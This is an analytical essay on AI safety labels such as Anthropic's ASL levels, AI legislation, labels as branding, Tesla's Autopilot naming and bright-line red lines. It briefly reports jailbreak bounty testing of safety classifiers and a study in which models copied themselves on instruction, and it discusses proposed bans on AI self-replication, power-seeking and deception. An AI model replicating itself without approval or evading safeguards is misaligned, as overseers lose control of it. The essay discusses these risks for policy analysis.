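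In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi sees the second framework as proof that Anthropic will, if it has to, write one document for the law and another "for real". He worries that a company could formally comply with any reporting rule without taking it seriously, and names xAI and Meta as companies that might.

There are better reasons to keep two documents, however. SB 53 covers much smaller disasters than the first RSP or OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, so a policy designed for the larger ones might not satisfy the law. A company may also set itself more ambitious goals if it can't be fined for missing them, and Anthropic's lawyers would probably remove the most useful sentences from the RSP if all of it were enforceable.

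But having two documents makes it harder to share a vocabulary. Someone who wants to know what Anthropic must do about a dangerous model has to find out which document a term comes from and whether it refers to a legal duty or a voluntary goal. Having two documents may be why Anthropic's system cards report a "Tier 2" for cyberattacks even though the RSP has no cyber threshold. The terms the public knows best, such as ASL-3, are now probably among the least important legally.

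### Who should write the definitions

The best argument for starting with the companies' terms is that companies have tried them on real models. Legislators in 2023 could only have guessed whether the ASL-3 safeguards were achievable, but by 2026 Anthropic could report that it had put them in place at a reasonable cost. In SB 53, the legislature described publishing frameworks as an industry best practice and gave inconsistent reporting as a reason to make publication mandatory.

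Definitions in a law can also go out of date. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) warn that rules based on a model's characteristics, such as the computing power used to train it, could quickly become outdated, and that a regulator might struggle to update them. They would rather regulate large AI companies as a whole. Their argument is about whom the law should cover, but it applies at least as well to thresholds for dangerous abilities, which are harder to measure than computing power.

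Legislators were probably right not to put any company's label into law, as Anthropic's levels show. If California had required "ASL-4 safeguards" in 2025, it would have been relying on a standard that Anthropic never finished and later abolished, in February 2026. With a requirement for ASL-3, courts would have had to decide which version of that standard applied.

Lawmakers could still have written their own minimum standard. Letting each company define its thresholds avoids forcing everyone to use Anthropic's or OpenAI's terms, but it also lets a careless company choose thresholds that its models will never reach. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that researchers at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, have a similar worry about stricter proposals. They think nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a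 model may become, so judging models one by one could give companies a "stamp of approval" while they continue dangerous work.

Other critics fear that large companies will use the definitions against smaller ones. Brivael Le Pogam, a startup founder quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), argues that rules for companies with large legal teams let those companies write the rules and keep others out. This is nearly the opposite complaint, because it assumes the rules will be hard to meet. The state laws give it little support, since they exempt companies with less than $500 million in revenue from most duties and let larger ones choose their own thresholds. The problem would be more serious if a national agency adopted one company's definitions for everyone.

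### The proposals of 2026

In June 2026, Amodei argued that transparency laws were no longer enough and that the government should regulate AI models somewhat like aircraft. Anthropic's accompanying proposal (2026) would require developers to test for a defined set of catastrophic risks and answer to an agency that could act on the results. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* lists the risks as cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research that could make the other three worse. A company would have to test for all four, even if its own framework had no label for one of them.

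The proposal would cover developers that train a model with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. A critic quoted in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) objects that today's leading models use about 100 times that much computing power, so draft legislation circulated by Anthropic could affect companies far behind the leaders. The revenue and spending thresholds in the June proposal mostly resolve this objection, if the draft also includes them. Anthropic eventually wants to replace the computing threshold with capability thresholds, which someone would have to define.

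The White House accord of September 2026 left that job to the companies. Anthropic and several other leading developers signed it with President Trump, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes it as a commitment by the companies to police themselves. A company can keep such a promise using its existing labels. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei, in an essay that month, also wanted companies to agree on standards without waiting for legislation, because passing laws takes time.

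In November, Amodei's next proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlined five principles for a federal law, including independent testing and a waiting period before a new model can help build its successor. Under the fifth, according to Hot Air, a qualified agency rather than the companies would set capability thresholds and the safeguards that go with them. The agency could block companies from training or releasing a model that was too capable for its safeguards, even if the model posed no imminent danger. Amodei suggested the AI safety body at NIST, the US standards institute, for this role.

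This is the same kind of if-then commitment as in the first RSP, but written by the agency instead of the company. If the agency called one of its thresholds "Level 3", the name would have the same meaning and consequence for every company, which has not been true of any company's label so far. The agency would still need people who understand these models, and many such people work for AI companies or for groups with close ties to those companies. Hot Air claims that Anthropic and its associates would effectively control the auditors. It supports this mostly with insinuations about their personal lives, but it is right that an agency without its own experts might copy a company's definitions.

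The threshold for automated AI research would be an early test. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want the government to specify when automated research becomes dangerous, to prepare for slowing AI development without concentrating power in a few companies. If an agency chose Anthropic's threshold, a doubling of the pace of progress, it would be adopting one that Anthropic has already told investors it has met. OpenAI's threshold, a fivefold speedup, would give every company much more room. Neither threshold is obviously right, and both companies would have a large financial interest in the agency's choice.

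Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, doubts that Anthropic would support such a law in practice. According to Common Dreams, he objects that the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted was an industry draft from October. By his account, that draft would have overridden some state AI laws and let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent catastrophic danger. If that is right, the draft would have ruled out the kind of blocking that Amodei proposed a month later. Bullock suggests writing Amodei's principles into a bill and seeing whether Anthropic backs it.

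Such a bill is unlikely to become law soon. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks it could get the 60 Senate votes needed to avoid a filibuster, but Trump opposes binding AI regulation and could veto the bill. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives. Democrats won 56 Senate seats and at least 250 House seats in November, so even if they all voted for it, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives.

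## Whether the labels work as branding

Until a law sets common definitions, AI companies will keep naming their own safety levels, and some people suspect they do it mostly for publicity. That suspicion is hard to test because an accurate label can also be good publicity. It is easier to test if a label counts as branding to the extent that it changes what people think of a company without giving them anything they could check.

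By this definition, the same label can be branding for one person and information for another. Someone who sees "ASL-3" in a headline might conclude that Anthropic is careful, or that its model is powerful, but has no way to check either. An auditor can inspect who has access to the model's weights and check whether the label reflects actual safeguards.

### What a company gains and loses by declaring a level

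In his November 2026 essay, Amodei acknowledges that many people joined Anthropic because of its reputation for one responsible practice or another. When these candidates accept a job, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was why. Once a few have done so, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He thinks customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect, and that people underestimate it because nobody organizes it.

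Amodei tells this as a story about how good practices spread, but it also explains how a reputation for safety helps a company. Job candidates usually haven't seen the safeguards when they accept an offer, but they do see them after they join. If the safeguards were imaginary, new employees would soon be disappointed, and some would talk. Most customers and journalists never see the safeguards, so recruiting gives a company a better reason to have real ones than sales or good press does.

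A high safety level can also help sell a model. A model that is too dangerous to sell without special protection is presumably very capable, and many customers want the most capable model they can get. This makes AI unusual, since a carmaker wouldn't expect to sell more cars by announcing that they might be dangerous.

ASL-3 imposed a real but bearable burden. The classifiers use extra computing power, which Anthropic expected to be "moderate", and they annoy customers when they block harmless questions. ASL-4 would have been far more burdensome. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of the policy, explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that people generally took ASL-4 to require protection against state-backed thieves. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that a model would need this protection within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build it in that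 time without pausing AI development, possibly for years, or restricting the models so much that the effect would be similar.

Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have been "extremely damaging to the company". Karnofsky writes that there seemed to be enormous pressure to declare that models lacked the relevant abilities and that safeguards were on track, though he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions. Williams and Freund describe the same incentive and warn that it could have misled people about the risk.

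A company may want to declare a level that sounds impressive and requires little of it, and avoid one that would stop its work. The levels a company hasn't declared are therefore as useful for detecting branding as the ones it has. Anthropic announced ASL-3 when it had the safeguards ready, and abolished ASL-4 before it had to use it. This is what one would expect if the levels were branding, but it doesn't prove bad faith, because the models may have been below the higher thresholds.

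Making the levels easier to declare may also weaken them as a signal. Williams and Freund think a pause would have shown credibly that Anthropic took a danger seriously. They don't expect the same reaction if the company publishes a report that calls the risk unacceptably high and then explains why it is releasing the model anyway. Karnofsky replies, in effect, that people find it easier to be honest about a risk when honesty doesn't trigger an unreasonable penalty.

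Both views are probably right. A label that places a heavy burden on a company is believable when the company uses it, but the company will be tempted not to. Lightening the burden removes that temptation but also makes the label easier to use for show. Anthropic's November 2026 determination about research automation fits either view, since honesty had become less burdensome by then, but investors might also have liked the news.

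### Critics who see marketing or a bid for regulation

In October 2025, David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, saying it used fear to bring about rules that suited it and hurt startups. Amodei replied that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers and that the company had supported SB 53's exemption for smaller developers.

Regulatory capture and branding are different accusations, though. A company could describe a danger accurately, with evidence anyone can check, and still profit from the resulting law. It could also use an empty label without wanting any law. Evidence that Anthropic lobbies for rules it can easily meet would therefore be a reason to examine its proposals closely, but it wouldn't show whether "ASL-3" is informative.

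Max Tegmark complains that Anthropic tells the public and investors different things about self-improving AI, which is closer to the branding charge. But Sacks thinks Anthropic exaggerates the danger, whereas Tegmark thinks it is real and that Anthropic is making it worse. Both could still be right that the company benefits from talking about it.

Amodei's broader reply is that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue, or a substantial part of its lead over competitors, to stay true to its mission. If that is true, it is good evidence against the charge, because a company that only wanted the reputation wouldn't give up much to get it. Outsiders would find the claim hard to verify, since they would have to know what Anthropic would have earned if it had chosen differently.

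Karnofsky writes that if a company makes a safety commitment just to look good, the commitment probably has little effect, and the company will probably abandon it once it would become a clear constraint. This provides a test, perhaps unintended, of Anthropic's own pause commitment, which the company dropped when its leaders expected to reach the higher thresholds soon. Karnofsky says the commitment was badly designed, was distorting the company's work and would have achieved little if Anthropic had paused alone. This may well be true, but a company that had never meant to keep its promise could do the same thing and give the same reasons, so people outside Anthropic can't tell from the decision alone whether its commitment was sincere.

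### ASL-3 as an internal deadline

The best evidence that ASL-3 had substance is the work Anthropic's staff did to meet it. Karnofsky, who stresses that he is speaking for himself, believes that Anthropic's models are harder to jailbreak for certain dangerous uses than they would have been without something very much like the RSP. Researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because the policy created pressure to stop jailbreaks.

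Inventing the classifiers was only part of the work. Engineers had to build them into the product, keep them running cheaply and update them whenever the product changed. Other employees had to handle customer complaints, decide who should get exemptions, and make sure partner companies offering Claude on their own platforms ran the same classifiers. Many of these people were busy with other things and had their own opinions about what was dangerous. Karnofsky thinks that without a public goal, only some of them would have cared about jailbreaks, and the protection would have been weak because so many things have to go right at once.

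Writing the public report on ASL-3 also exposed the weakest points in the staff's own argument, because they had to collect information from all over the company. Later, when someone proposed loosening a classifier or granting an exemption, colleagues often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next version of the report.

Karnofsky thinks the ASL-3 deadline worked mainly because missing a publicly declared goal would have been embarrassing, rather than because Anthropic might have had to stop training models. If nobody outside Anthropic had heard of ASL-3, missing the deadline would have been less embarrassing, and staff would have had less reason to hurry. The reputation Anthropic stood to gain from the label also motivated the work, so evidence that ASL-3 improved its image isn't evidence that the label was empty.

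The results for security were less impressive. Karnofsky credits the RSP with a concerted effort that expanded the company's capacity for security work and helped it introduce limits sooner on how fast data can leave its systems. But he worries that the focus on model weights distracted from many small, unglamorous improvements that would have protected the company against more kinds of attack.

He also says people at Anthropic interpreted the ASL-3 security standard in two ways. The stricter interpretation required that even technically skilled employees with permission to use the weights be unable to steal them, which he considers unrealistic in the time available. The looser one didn't require the company to stop such insiders, and he thinks Anthropic would probably meet it even without the new limits on outgoing data, the measure that got the most attention.

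This fits his general conclusion that such goals work best when they are ambitious but achievable. He compares it to a 5K race, which a runner will finish faster by trying for a personal record than for a world record. The rules against jailbreaks were like the personal record. When he watched Anthropic prepare for ASL-4, the urgency had gone, because the choice seemed to be between long shots and ordinary gradual improvements.

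Karnofsky works for Anthropic and had a large part in writing its policy, so he has reasons to think the policy did some good. But he was arguing for replacing the old version, and he says he isn't sure the work on jailbreaks was worth the effort. It is also hard to know what Anthropic would have built without the label. OpenAI put its own safeguards against biological misuse on ChatGPT agent two months after ASL-3 took effect, which might suggest that all the leading companies would have done this anyway. But OpenAI also had a public framework and a label, so the comparison doesn't show what either label contributed.

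### Which parts outsiders have tested

People can check some parts of ASL-3 much better than others. The table covers the checks Anthropic described when it activated ASL-3 in May 2025 and a yearly review in version 3.0 of the RSP.

| Part | Who outside the company checks it | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers | Researchers who earn rewards for reporting jailbreaks | How many jailbreaks people find and keep to themselves |
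| Design of the security controls | Auditors, who reviewed an early version | What the auditors found |
| Company security in general | Auditors for several security certificates, and experts who carry out simulated attacks | Whether the company meets ASL-3 in particular |
| Compliance with the policy's main procedures | A third party, once a year | Whether following the procedures makes the models safe |

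The classifiers have had the most convincing test. Before launching Claude Opus 4, Anthropic worked with HackerOne, which runs bug bounty programs, to let researchers attack the new classifiers on the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It continued the program with Opus 4. Anthropic says this and other red-teaming revealed a few potentially effective jailbreaks, which it found ways to fix. Customers can also tell that the classifiers exist, because they sometimes block harmless questions.

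Much less of the security work is visible. Anthropic reported that audits of its early design had led to "important suggestions", but didn't say what they were. It has certificates that require outside audits, such as SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001. However, many ordinary software companies have the same certificates, which don't show that a criminal group would fail to steal a model's weights. Anthropic also listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" as work it still had to do, so some of the controls had gaps when the company declared the standard met. Outsiders don't know how many gaps there were or how serious they were.

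Anthropic's newer Risk Reports haven't fully solved this. Williams and Freund welcome them, but think the company is still largely "grading its own homework".

By the definition above, "ASL-3" is partly branding, and more so for security than for misuse. Anthropic seems to have done substantial work on both. But anyone who trusts the company more because of its 100 new security controls is mostly relying on its word, while those who trust the misuse classifiers can at least point to people who have been trying to break them.

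### How names changed what drivers thought was safe

Whether a label changes people's beliefs is a separate question, and the best evidence on it comes from cars. SAE International, an organization that writes engineering standards, divides driving automation into six levels:

| Level | What the system does | What the person has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or brief help, such as emergency braking | Drive |
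| 1 | Steers or controls the speed | Do the rest and supervise |
| 2 | Steers and controls the speed | Watch the road the whole time |
| 3 | Drives in limited conditions | Take over when the system asks |
| 4 | Drives in limited conditions and can stop safely by itself | Nothing while it is driving |
| 5 | Drives in all conditions | Nothing |

Driving automation levels describe who is responsible for the driving, not how well the car drives. A badly designed Level 3 system could easily cause more accidents than a good Level 2 system.

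Carmakers don't have to sell their systems under these names. Some companies use "Level 2+", which isn't on SAE's scale and usually means a Level 2 system with extra features, such as hands-free driving on certain highways. The plus sign suggests that the car is partway to Level 3, but the driver still has to watch the road the whole time, as in any Level 2 car. Others use product names that don't mention a level, such as Tesla's "Autopilot".

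The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American nonprofit funded by car insurers, studied whether these names affect what people think they can safely do. It surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,005 drivers by telephone (Teoh 2020, *What's in a name?*) in October and November 2018 (Sumagaysay 2019, *Study*).

Each driver answered questions about two Level 2 systems, chosen at random from five: Autopilot, Cadillac's Super Cruise, Nissan's ProPilot Assist, BMW's Driving Assistant Plus, and Traffic Jam Assist, a name that both Audi and Acura used. The interviewers gave only the system's name, without mentioning the carmaker or what the system could do, according to AASHTO Journal's *IIHS Studies Find Motorists Get 'Confused' by Vehicle Automation Technology*. They then asked whether it would be safe to do things such as taking one's hands off the wheel or talking on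 a cell phone while using the system.

People were more likely to consider each behavior in the survey safe with "Autopilot" than with any of the other four names. Responses to those four differed much less from one another. The percentages below are from InsideEVs' *IIHS*, and the last column is based on the institute's description of the systems in The Truth About Cars' *Some Drivers Still Oblivious About Automated Systems, IIHS Faults the Name Game* (2019).

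| Name | Drivers who thought it was safe to take their hands off the wheel | Did the system warn drivers who did so? |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot | 48% | Yes |
| ProPilot Assist | 33% | Yes |
| Super Cruise | 27% | No |

About 800 people answered questions about each name (2,005 × 2 ÷ 5), so the 15-point gap between Autopilot and ProPilot Assist has a margin of error of roughly 5 points and is very unlikely to be due to chance. Six percent thought it would be safe to nap while using Autopilot, compared with 3% for the other systems.

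Super Cruise was the only one of the five systems that didn't warn drivers when their hands left the wheel, because it used a camera to check that they were looking at the road, as the driver-safety company eDriving notes. Yet among these three names, people were least likely to accept hands-free driving with Super Cruise, the one system that allowed for it. Going by the names made people too confident in general and also led them to rank the systems in the wrong order.

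The survey measured what people said on the phone, which may differ from what they do on a highway, and few of them had driven a car with such a system. Many had probably heard of Tesla's Autopilot in the news, so their answers may reflect the product's reputation as well as its name. Tesla disputed the conclusion and, according to Digital Trends, claimed that its own research showed something completely different. Still, people were randomly assigned to hear each name, so differences between the groups are unlikely to explain the gap.

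The institute's president said in Claims Journal's *Tesla's Autopilot Found Most Likely to Confuse Drivers on Safety* (2019) that Tesla's manual clearly describes the steering function as "hands-on", but that the message hadn't reached everybody. Teoh concludes that a name can't teach people how to use a system, but it is one piece of information they have, so it shouldn't mislead them.

### What regulators did about Tesla's names

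California's Department of Motor Vehicles took Tesla to an administrative court over the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", a more advanced package. It also objected to Tesla's promise on its website of trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". After a five-day hearing in July 2025, the judge agreed that the names were misleading and wrote that they follow "a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers" (quoted in Electrek, 2026).

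The judge proposed suspending Tesla's licenses to make and sell cars in the state for 30 days. In December 2025, the California DMV accepted the judge's findings but put the manufacturing suspension permanently on hold and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of "Autopilot" before it would suspend the dealer license (*DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". It then stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing, and on February 17, 2026, the DMV announced that there would be no suspension (*Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026).

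That same month, Tesla asked a Los Angeles court to throw out the order, which it said "wrongfully and baselessly" labels it a false advertiser (Konnath, *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser*, 2026). Tesla mainly argues that nobody could buy or use the features without seeing "clear and repeated statements" that they don't make the car autonomous (Los Angeles Times, *Tesla pushes back against California's regulators*, 2026). The lawsuit appeared unresolved in early December 2026.

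Buyers have had more trouble than the regulator. In October 2026, a federal appeals court ruled that a group of them couldn't sue Tesla together over its self-driving claims. Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes* reports that the court ruled this way because the buyers hadn't proved they had all seen the same statement on Tesla's website. They have asked the full court to reconsider.

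Tesla gave up the name more easily in Europe, where it needed approval for the product. On October 6, 2026, Germany's transport ministry called "Full Self-Driving" somewhat misleading. Three days later, Tesla's European websites were offering the same system as "Tesla Assisted Driving", according to Centrum.cz's *Tesla v Evropě ustoupila Berlínu a škrtla „Full Self-Driving“* (2026). Tesla had proposed the change itself, and Germany promised in return to support the system in a vote of EU countries. Sweden and France still objected to how the software handles speed limits and checks that the driver is paying attention, which a new name doesn't affect.

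In the United States, Tesla continued to sell the system as "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". Drivers in Berlin and Dallas have the same duty to watch the road, but only the driver in Dallas bought something called self-driving. Since the name can change without changing what the driver must do, the difference between the two names is almost purely branding.

### How far the comparison with cars goes

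A correct explanation elsewhere doesn't cancel the impression a name makes. Of the findings about Autopilot, this one applies best to AI safety levels. Tesla says in its defense that it repeatedly told buyers the truth. Anthropic could say the same about ASL-3, but some journalists still called Opus 4 a "Level 3" model despite its explanation, much as some drivers thought they could trust Autopilot with their hands off the wheel.

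The effect probably differs in size for AI safety levels, and it may depend on the kind of name. "Autopilot" had a meaning before Tesla used it, and people apply that meaning to the car. "High" and "Critical" are also ordinary words, so they may well shape people's beliefs similarly. Someone who hasn't heard of "ASL-3" can tell only that it is higher than ASL-2. Such a code is less likely to mislead people at first, but it also gives them less information, so they may rely more on the words around it in a headline.

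The mistakes also have different consequences. A driver who overestimates Autopilot may stop watching the road and crash. In 2025, a Miami jury found Tesla partly responsible for a fatal crash involving Autopilot and ordered it to pay $240 million (Los Angeles Times, *DMV decides not to suspend Tesla sales in California over deceptive marketing*, 2026). Someone who misunderstands ASL-3 doesn't operate the safeguards and is unlikely to hurt anyone by using Claude the wrong way. The damage is more likely to come through voters, investors or officials who fear a model too much or trust its safeguards too much.

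It is also easier to prove that a car feature's name is misleading. The DMV could check the name "Full Self-Driving" against whether the car needs a driver. If an AI company called its safeguards adequate, a regulator would have to find out whether terrorists could get past them, and might not know until some had done so. SB 53's ban on misleading statements would cover that claim, but a bare code like "ASL-3" isn't specific enough to be false.

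No comparable survey of AI safety labels seems to exist, although one would be cheap to run. Researchers could copy the IIHS design by showing people randomly chosen labels, such as "ASL-3", "High", "Critical" and "CBRN-3", without naming the company. They could ask how dangerous people think a model with that label is, how well the company guards it and whether they would trust the company with a more powerful one. "High" in biology and "CBRN-3" describe roughly the same ability, so any large difference in people's answers about them would have to come from the names.

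## Whether one bright line is clearer and easier to verify

Every label discussed so far belongs to a scale, and people have to know the scale to understand the label. Some scientists and campaigners would prefer a bright line, a single limit that applies to every company and that each either has or hasn't crossed. They usually call it a red line when crossing it is forbidden.

A line like "no AI may copy itself without permission" fits in a headline, and people can remember it without learning a whole scale of levels. Crossing it would be news, while a move from one level to the next mostly interests people who know how the levels differ. A single line should also be harder to weaken gradually. Anthropic was able to exclude more employees from ASL-3 security by changing a footnote, and the level kept the same name. It is much harder to make a small exception to an absolute ban, because everyone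 can see the first one.

### Why "none" is easier to agree on than "some"

Thomas Schelling, who introduced focal points, made the classic argument for bright lines in *Arms and Influence* (1966). He asked why the armies fighting in Europe in the Second World War didn't use poison gas against each other, although both sides had it. They could have limited its use in many ways, such as using it only against soldiers or only in defense, but enemies who can't negotiate are unlikely to settle on the same partial limit. Allowing some gas raises "complicated questions of how much, where, under what circumstances", Schelling wrote, while "no gas" raises far fewer. He thought the same was true of nuclear weapons, because once a country has used a small one, there is no obvious place for either side to stop.

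Schelling also described how people wear down a limit. A child told not to go in the water sits on the bank and puts their feet in, then stands up, then wades, then goes a little deeper. No single step seems worth a fight to the parent, who is soon shouting at the child not to swim out of sight.

This story supports a bright line but also shows a weakness. "Don't go in the water" already ruled out going in at all, and the child got around it by testing what counts as "in". A rule of "none" removes arguments about how much is allowed, but people can still argue about what the rule covers.

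### How limits on nuclear tests worked

Nuclear testing offers a good way to check Schelling's argument because countries have tried both kinds of limit. In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to conduct underground tests of weapons larger than 150 kilotons, about ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. The number was clear, but neither country could easily check whether the other was respecting it.

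American scientists estimated the size of Soviet tests from the seismic waves they produced. The rock under the American test site in Nevada absorbs more of the waves' energy than the rock under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan, so the same explosion measured about 0.4 higher in magnitude in Kazakhstan. Magnitude rises by roughly 0.8 when an explosion becomes ten times as powerful, so a difference of 0.4 corresponds to a factor of about 3 in power (10 to the power of 0.4 ÷ 0.8). Someone who applied the Nevada scale to a legal Soviet test of 150 kilotons would estimate it at about 470 kilotons.

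The Americans knew about the difference but disagreed about how much to correct for it. In 1984, the Reagan administration said the Soviet Union had probably broken the limit. Four years later, the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science, concluded that the Soviet tests were consistent with it. The treaty didn't enter into force until 1990, after the two countries agreed to let each other take measurements at their test sites. They had also agreed that one or two slight, accidental breaches a year wouldn't count as violations, so even the 150-kiloton limit was not entirely strict.

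The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids all nuclear explosions. Proving a violation only requires showing that an explosion was nuclear, which is usually much easier than estimating its size. The treaty still isn't in force, because several countries whose approval it needs haven't ratified it. But after India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, only North Korea openly did so over the next quarter of a century.

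The full ban didn't end the arguments. In 2019, American officials said Russia had probably carried out very low-yield nuclear experiments. Such experiments are hard to detect, and the treaty doesn't define the smallest explosion that counts. Still, a country probably learns much less from a tiny secret experiment than from a test near 150 kilotons, so the remaining uncertainty is about less important breaches.

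This history mostly supports Schelling, but it can't prove that the full ban itself stopped the testing. The Cold War had ended, and the Soviet Union had last tested in 1990 and the United States in 1992, years before the treaty existed. Countries with a lot of test data could also replace some of their tests with computer simulations. AI companies have no similar substitute that would let them stop training more powerful models and keep most of the benefits.

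Anthropic has pointed to another nuclear agreement, on intermediate-range missiles, as a loose model for slowing or pausing AI development. According to Scientific American, the company wanted the leading AI developers to take part and to be able to show credibly that they had slowed down. Under the 1987 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union had to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with a range of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. Inspectors didn't have to count remaining missiles, because finding even one would show a violation.

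That agreement eventually collapsed in a dispute over the range of a new Russian missile. The United States said it could fly more than 500 kilometers, while Russia said 480. The United States withdrew in 2019. A limit of "none" had worked well for missiles that everyone agreed were covered, but it couldn't settle whether this one was.

### Red lines proposed for AI

Three public appeals have called for red lines in AI.

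| Appeal | The line | Who would check | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Dialogues on AI Safety, Beijing statement (March 2024) | Five lines: copying or improving itself without human approval, seeking undue power, substantial help with weapons of mass destruction, serious autonomous cyberattacks, and misleading people about any of these | Governments | They would register large models and training runs, and developers would have to show that their models won't cross a line |
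| Global Call for AI Red Lines (September 2025) | Governments should choose the lines by the end of 2026 | Governments, probably with an independent body | Left to the agreement |
| Statement on Superintelligence (October 2025) | No development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely, and strong public support | Not specified | Not specified |

The Beijing statement came from a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and the computer scientist Andrew Yao. It is the most detailed of the three, but it has five bright lines rather than one, and two of them depend on words like "substantially" and "serious".

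The Beijing statement on red lines put the burden of proof on developers, as Anthropic did in version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), which Holden Karnofsky wrote before he joined Anthropic, mentions the Beijing meeting as one place where people explored similar ideas. The difference between a red line and a safety level can therefore be small. If a company promises not to release a model with a certain ability until it has adequate safeguards, it has drawn a line that it can cross once those safeguards are ready.

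The Global Call was presented during the UN General Assembly with the support of more than 200 prominent people, including several Nobel Prize winners. It suggested possible red lines, such as bans on self-replicating AI and on giving AI control of nuclear weapons, but left the choice to governments. This made it easier to sign, because people could support red lines without agreeing on where they should be, but it also means that the call doesn't yet prohibit anything specific. A month before the deadline, the international step that Amodei praised was a US-China hotline for reporting incidents, which doesn't prohibit anything either.

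The Future of Life Institute's superintelligence statement draws a real line in a single sentence. Its signatories included Steve Bannon, a former strategist for Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, national security adviser under Barack Obama. Their signatures are good evidence that a simple line can unite people with so little in common, who would probably never have agreed on a twenty-page framework.

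It would be hard to enforce, though. The signatories meant AI that greatly outperforms all humans on essentially all intellectual tasks, but to stop a company from developing such a system, a government would have to be able to tell beforehand that a training run will produce one. A bill by Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders has the same problem. Casar described its aim as banning AI "too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams. Voters can easily understand that aim, but the most obvious proof that an AI is too powerful to control would come only after people had lost control of it.

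### Wording, measurement and verification

People who call a line "clear" may mean any of three things. The wording is clear if most readers agree on what the line forbids. The trigger is measurable if people can observe, ideally before any harm, whether a developer has crossed the line. The line is verifiable if outsiders can make that observation without trusting the developer. The 150-kiloton limit had clear wording and a trigger that scientists could measure on site, but for 16 years outsiders had no good way to verify it.

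Four possible lines for AI do quite differently on these points. The scores are rough judgments.

| Line | Clear wording | Measurable trigger | Outside verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training run above 10²⁶ operations | Good | Good, since companies can count operations | Fair, since big data centers are hard to hide but inspectors need access to see what the chips are doing |
| No self-replication without human approval | Fair, since "copy" and "approval" need definitions | Fair, since a test shows what a model can do but not what it will do | Fair, since outsiders can repeat a test but might miss a real escape |
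| No substantial help with biological weapons | Poor, since "substantial" has no number | Poor, since good trials are slow and often unclear | Poor, since it takes rare expertise and many results stay secret |
| No use of a new model to build its successor for 60 to 90 days | Fair, since the days are clear but the models covered are not | Fair, since anyone can count days once they know the starting date | Poor today, but fairly easy to improve |

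The compute limit is the easiest to verify. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 30,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips three months at 40% of their top speed, and a company can't easily hide a building with that many chips. But an outsider who sees the building can't tell whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions, so inspectors would need records or monitoring equipment inside.

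However, computing power is only a rough guide to danger, and it becomes less accurate over time. Anthropic estimates that better methods make the same amount of computing power 8.4 times as effective each year. If that continued, after two years a company could stay under the limit and still train a model that would have needed about 70 times the limit at the start. Lawmakers could lower the limit every year, but then people would have to learn a new number each time.

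Self-replication looks much closer to Schelling's "no gas", because a model either has copied itself or hasn't. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University told two freely available models, one made by Meta and one by Alibaba, to create a working copy of themselves on a computer. Meta's model succeeded in 50% of trials and Alibaba's in 90%.

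It isn't clear that either model had crossed the line. The Beijing statement forbids copying without human approval and assistance, but the researchers had asked for the copies and provided the tools. Making a copy on a computer that already holds the model's files is also much easier than breaking into someone else's computer. But parts of the Beijing wording suggest that the line forbids AI that is *able* to replicate, and on that reading the result looks more like a breach. Both companies went on to release more capable models. Apparently, a claim that AI has crossed a red line isn't enough to stop anyone if people can reasonably disagree about whether it has.

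Help with biological weapons is probably the most worrying of these dangers and the hardest to define with a bright line. Karnofsky's example of an if-then commitment in the Carnegie Endowment paper describes an AI that can walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. That ability is easy to picture but, as Anthropic's experience with the zone of ambiguity shows, hard to test for in a real model. A ban on any help would have a clearer trigger, but it would also cover every model that can explain how a virus enters a cell.

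### A waiting period of 14 days, or 60 to 90

On November 30, 2026, Amodei proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a new model can be used to make future models more capable. Part of the proposal's appeal is that days are easy to count. He wants to prevent AI models from building their own successors without human intervention or understanding. He suggested a delay because banning the use of AI in AI research altogether is difficult, since companies have long used it for mundane jobs such as writing code to filter data. A qualified agency could extend the waiting period.

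Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* reports that the company may lengthen it over time.

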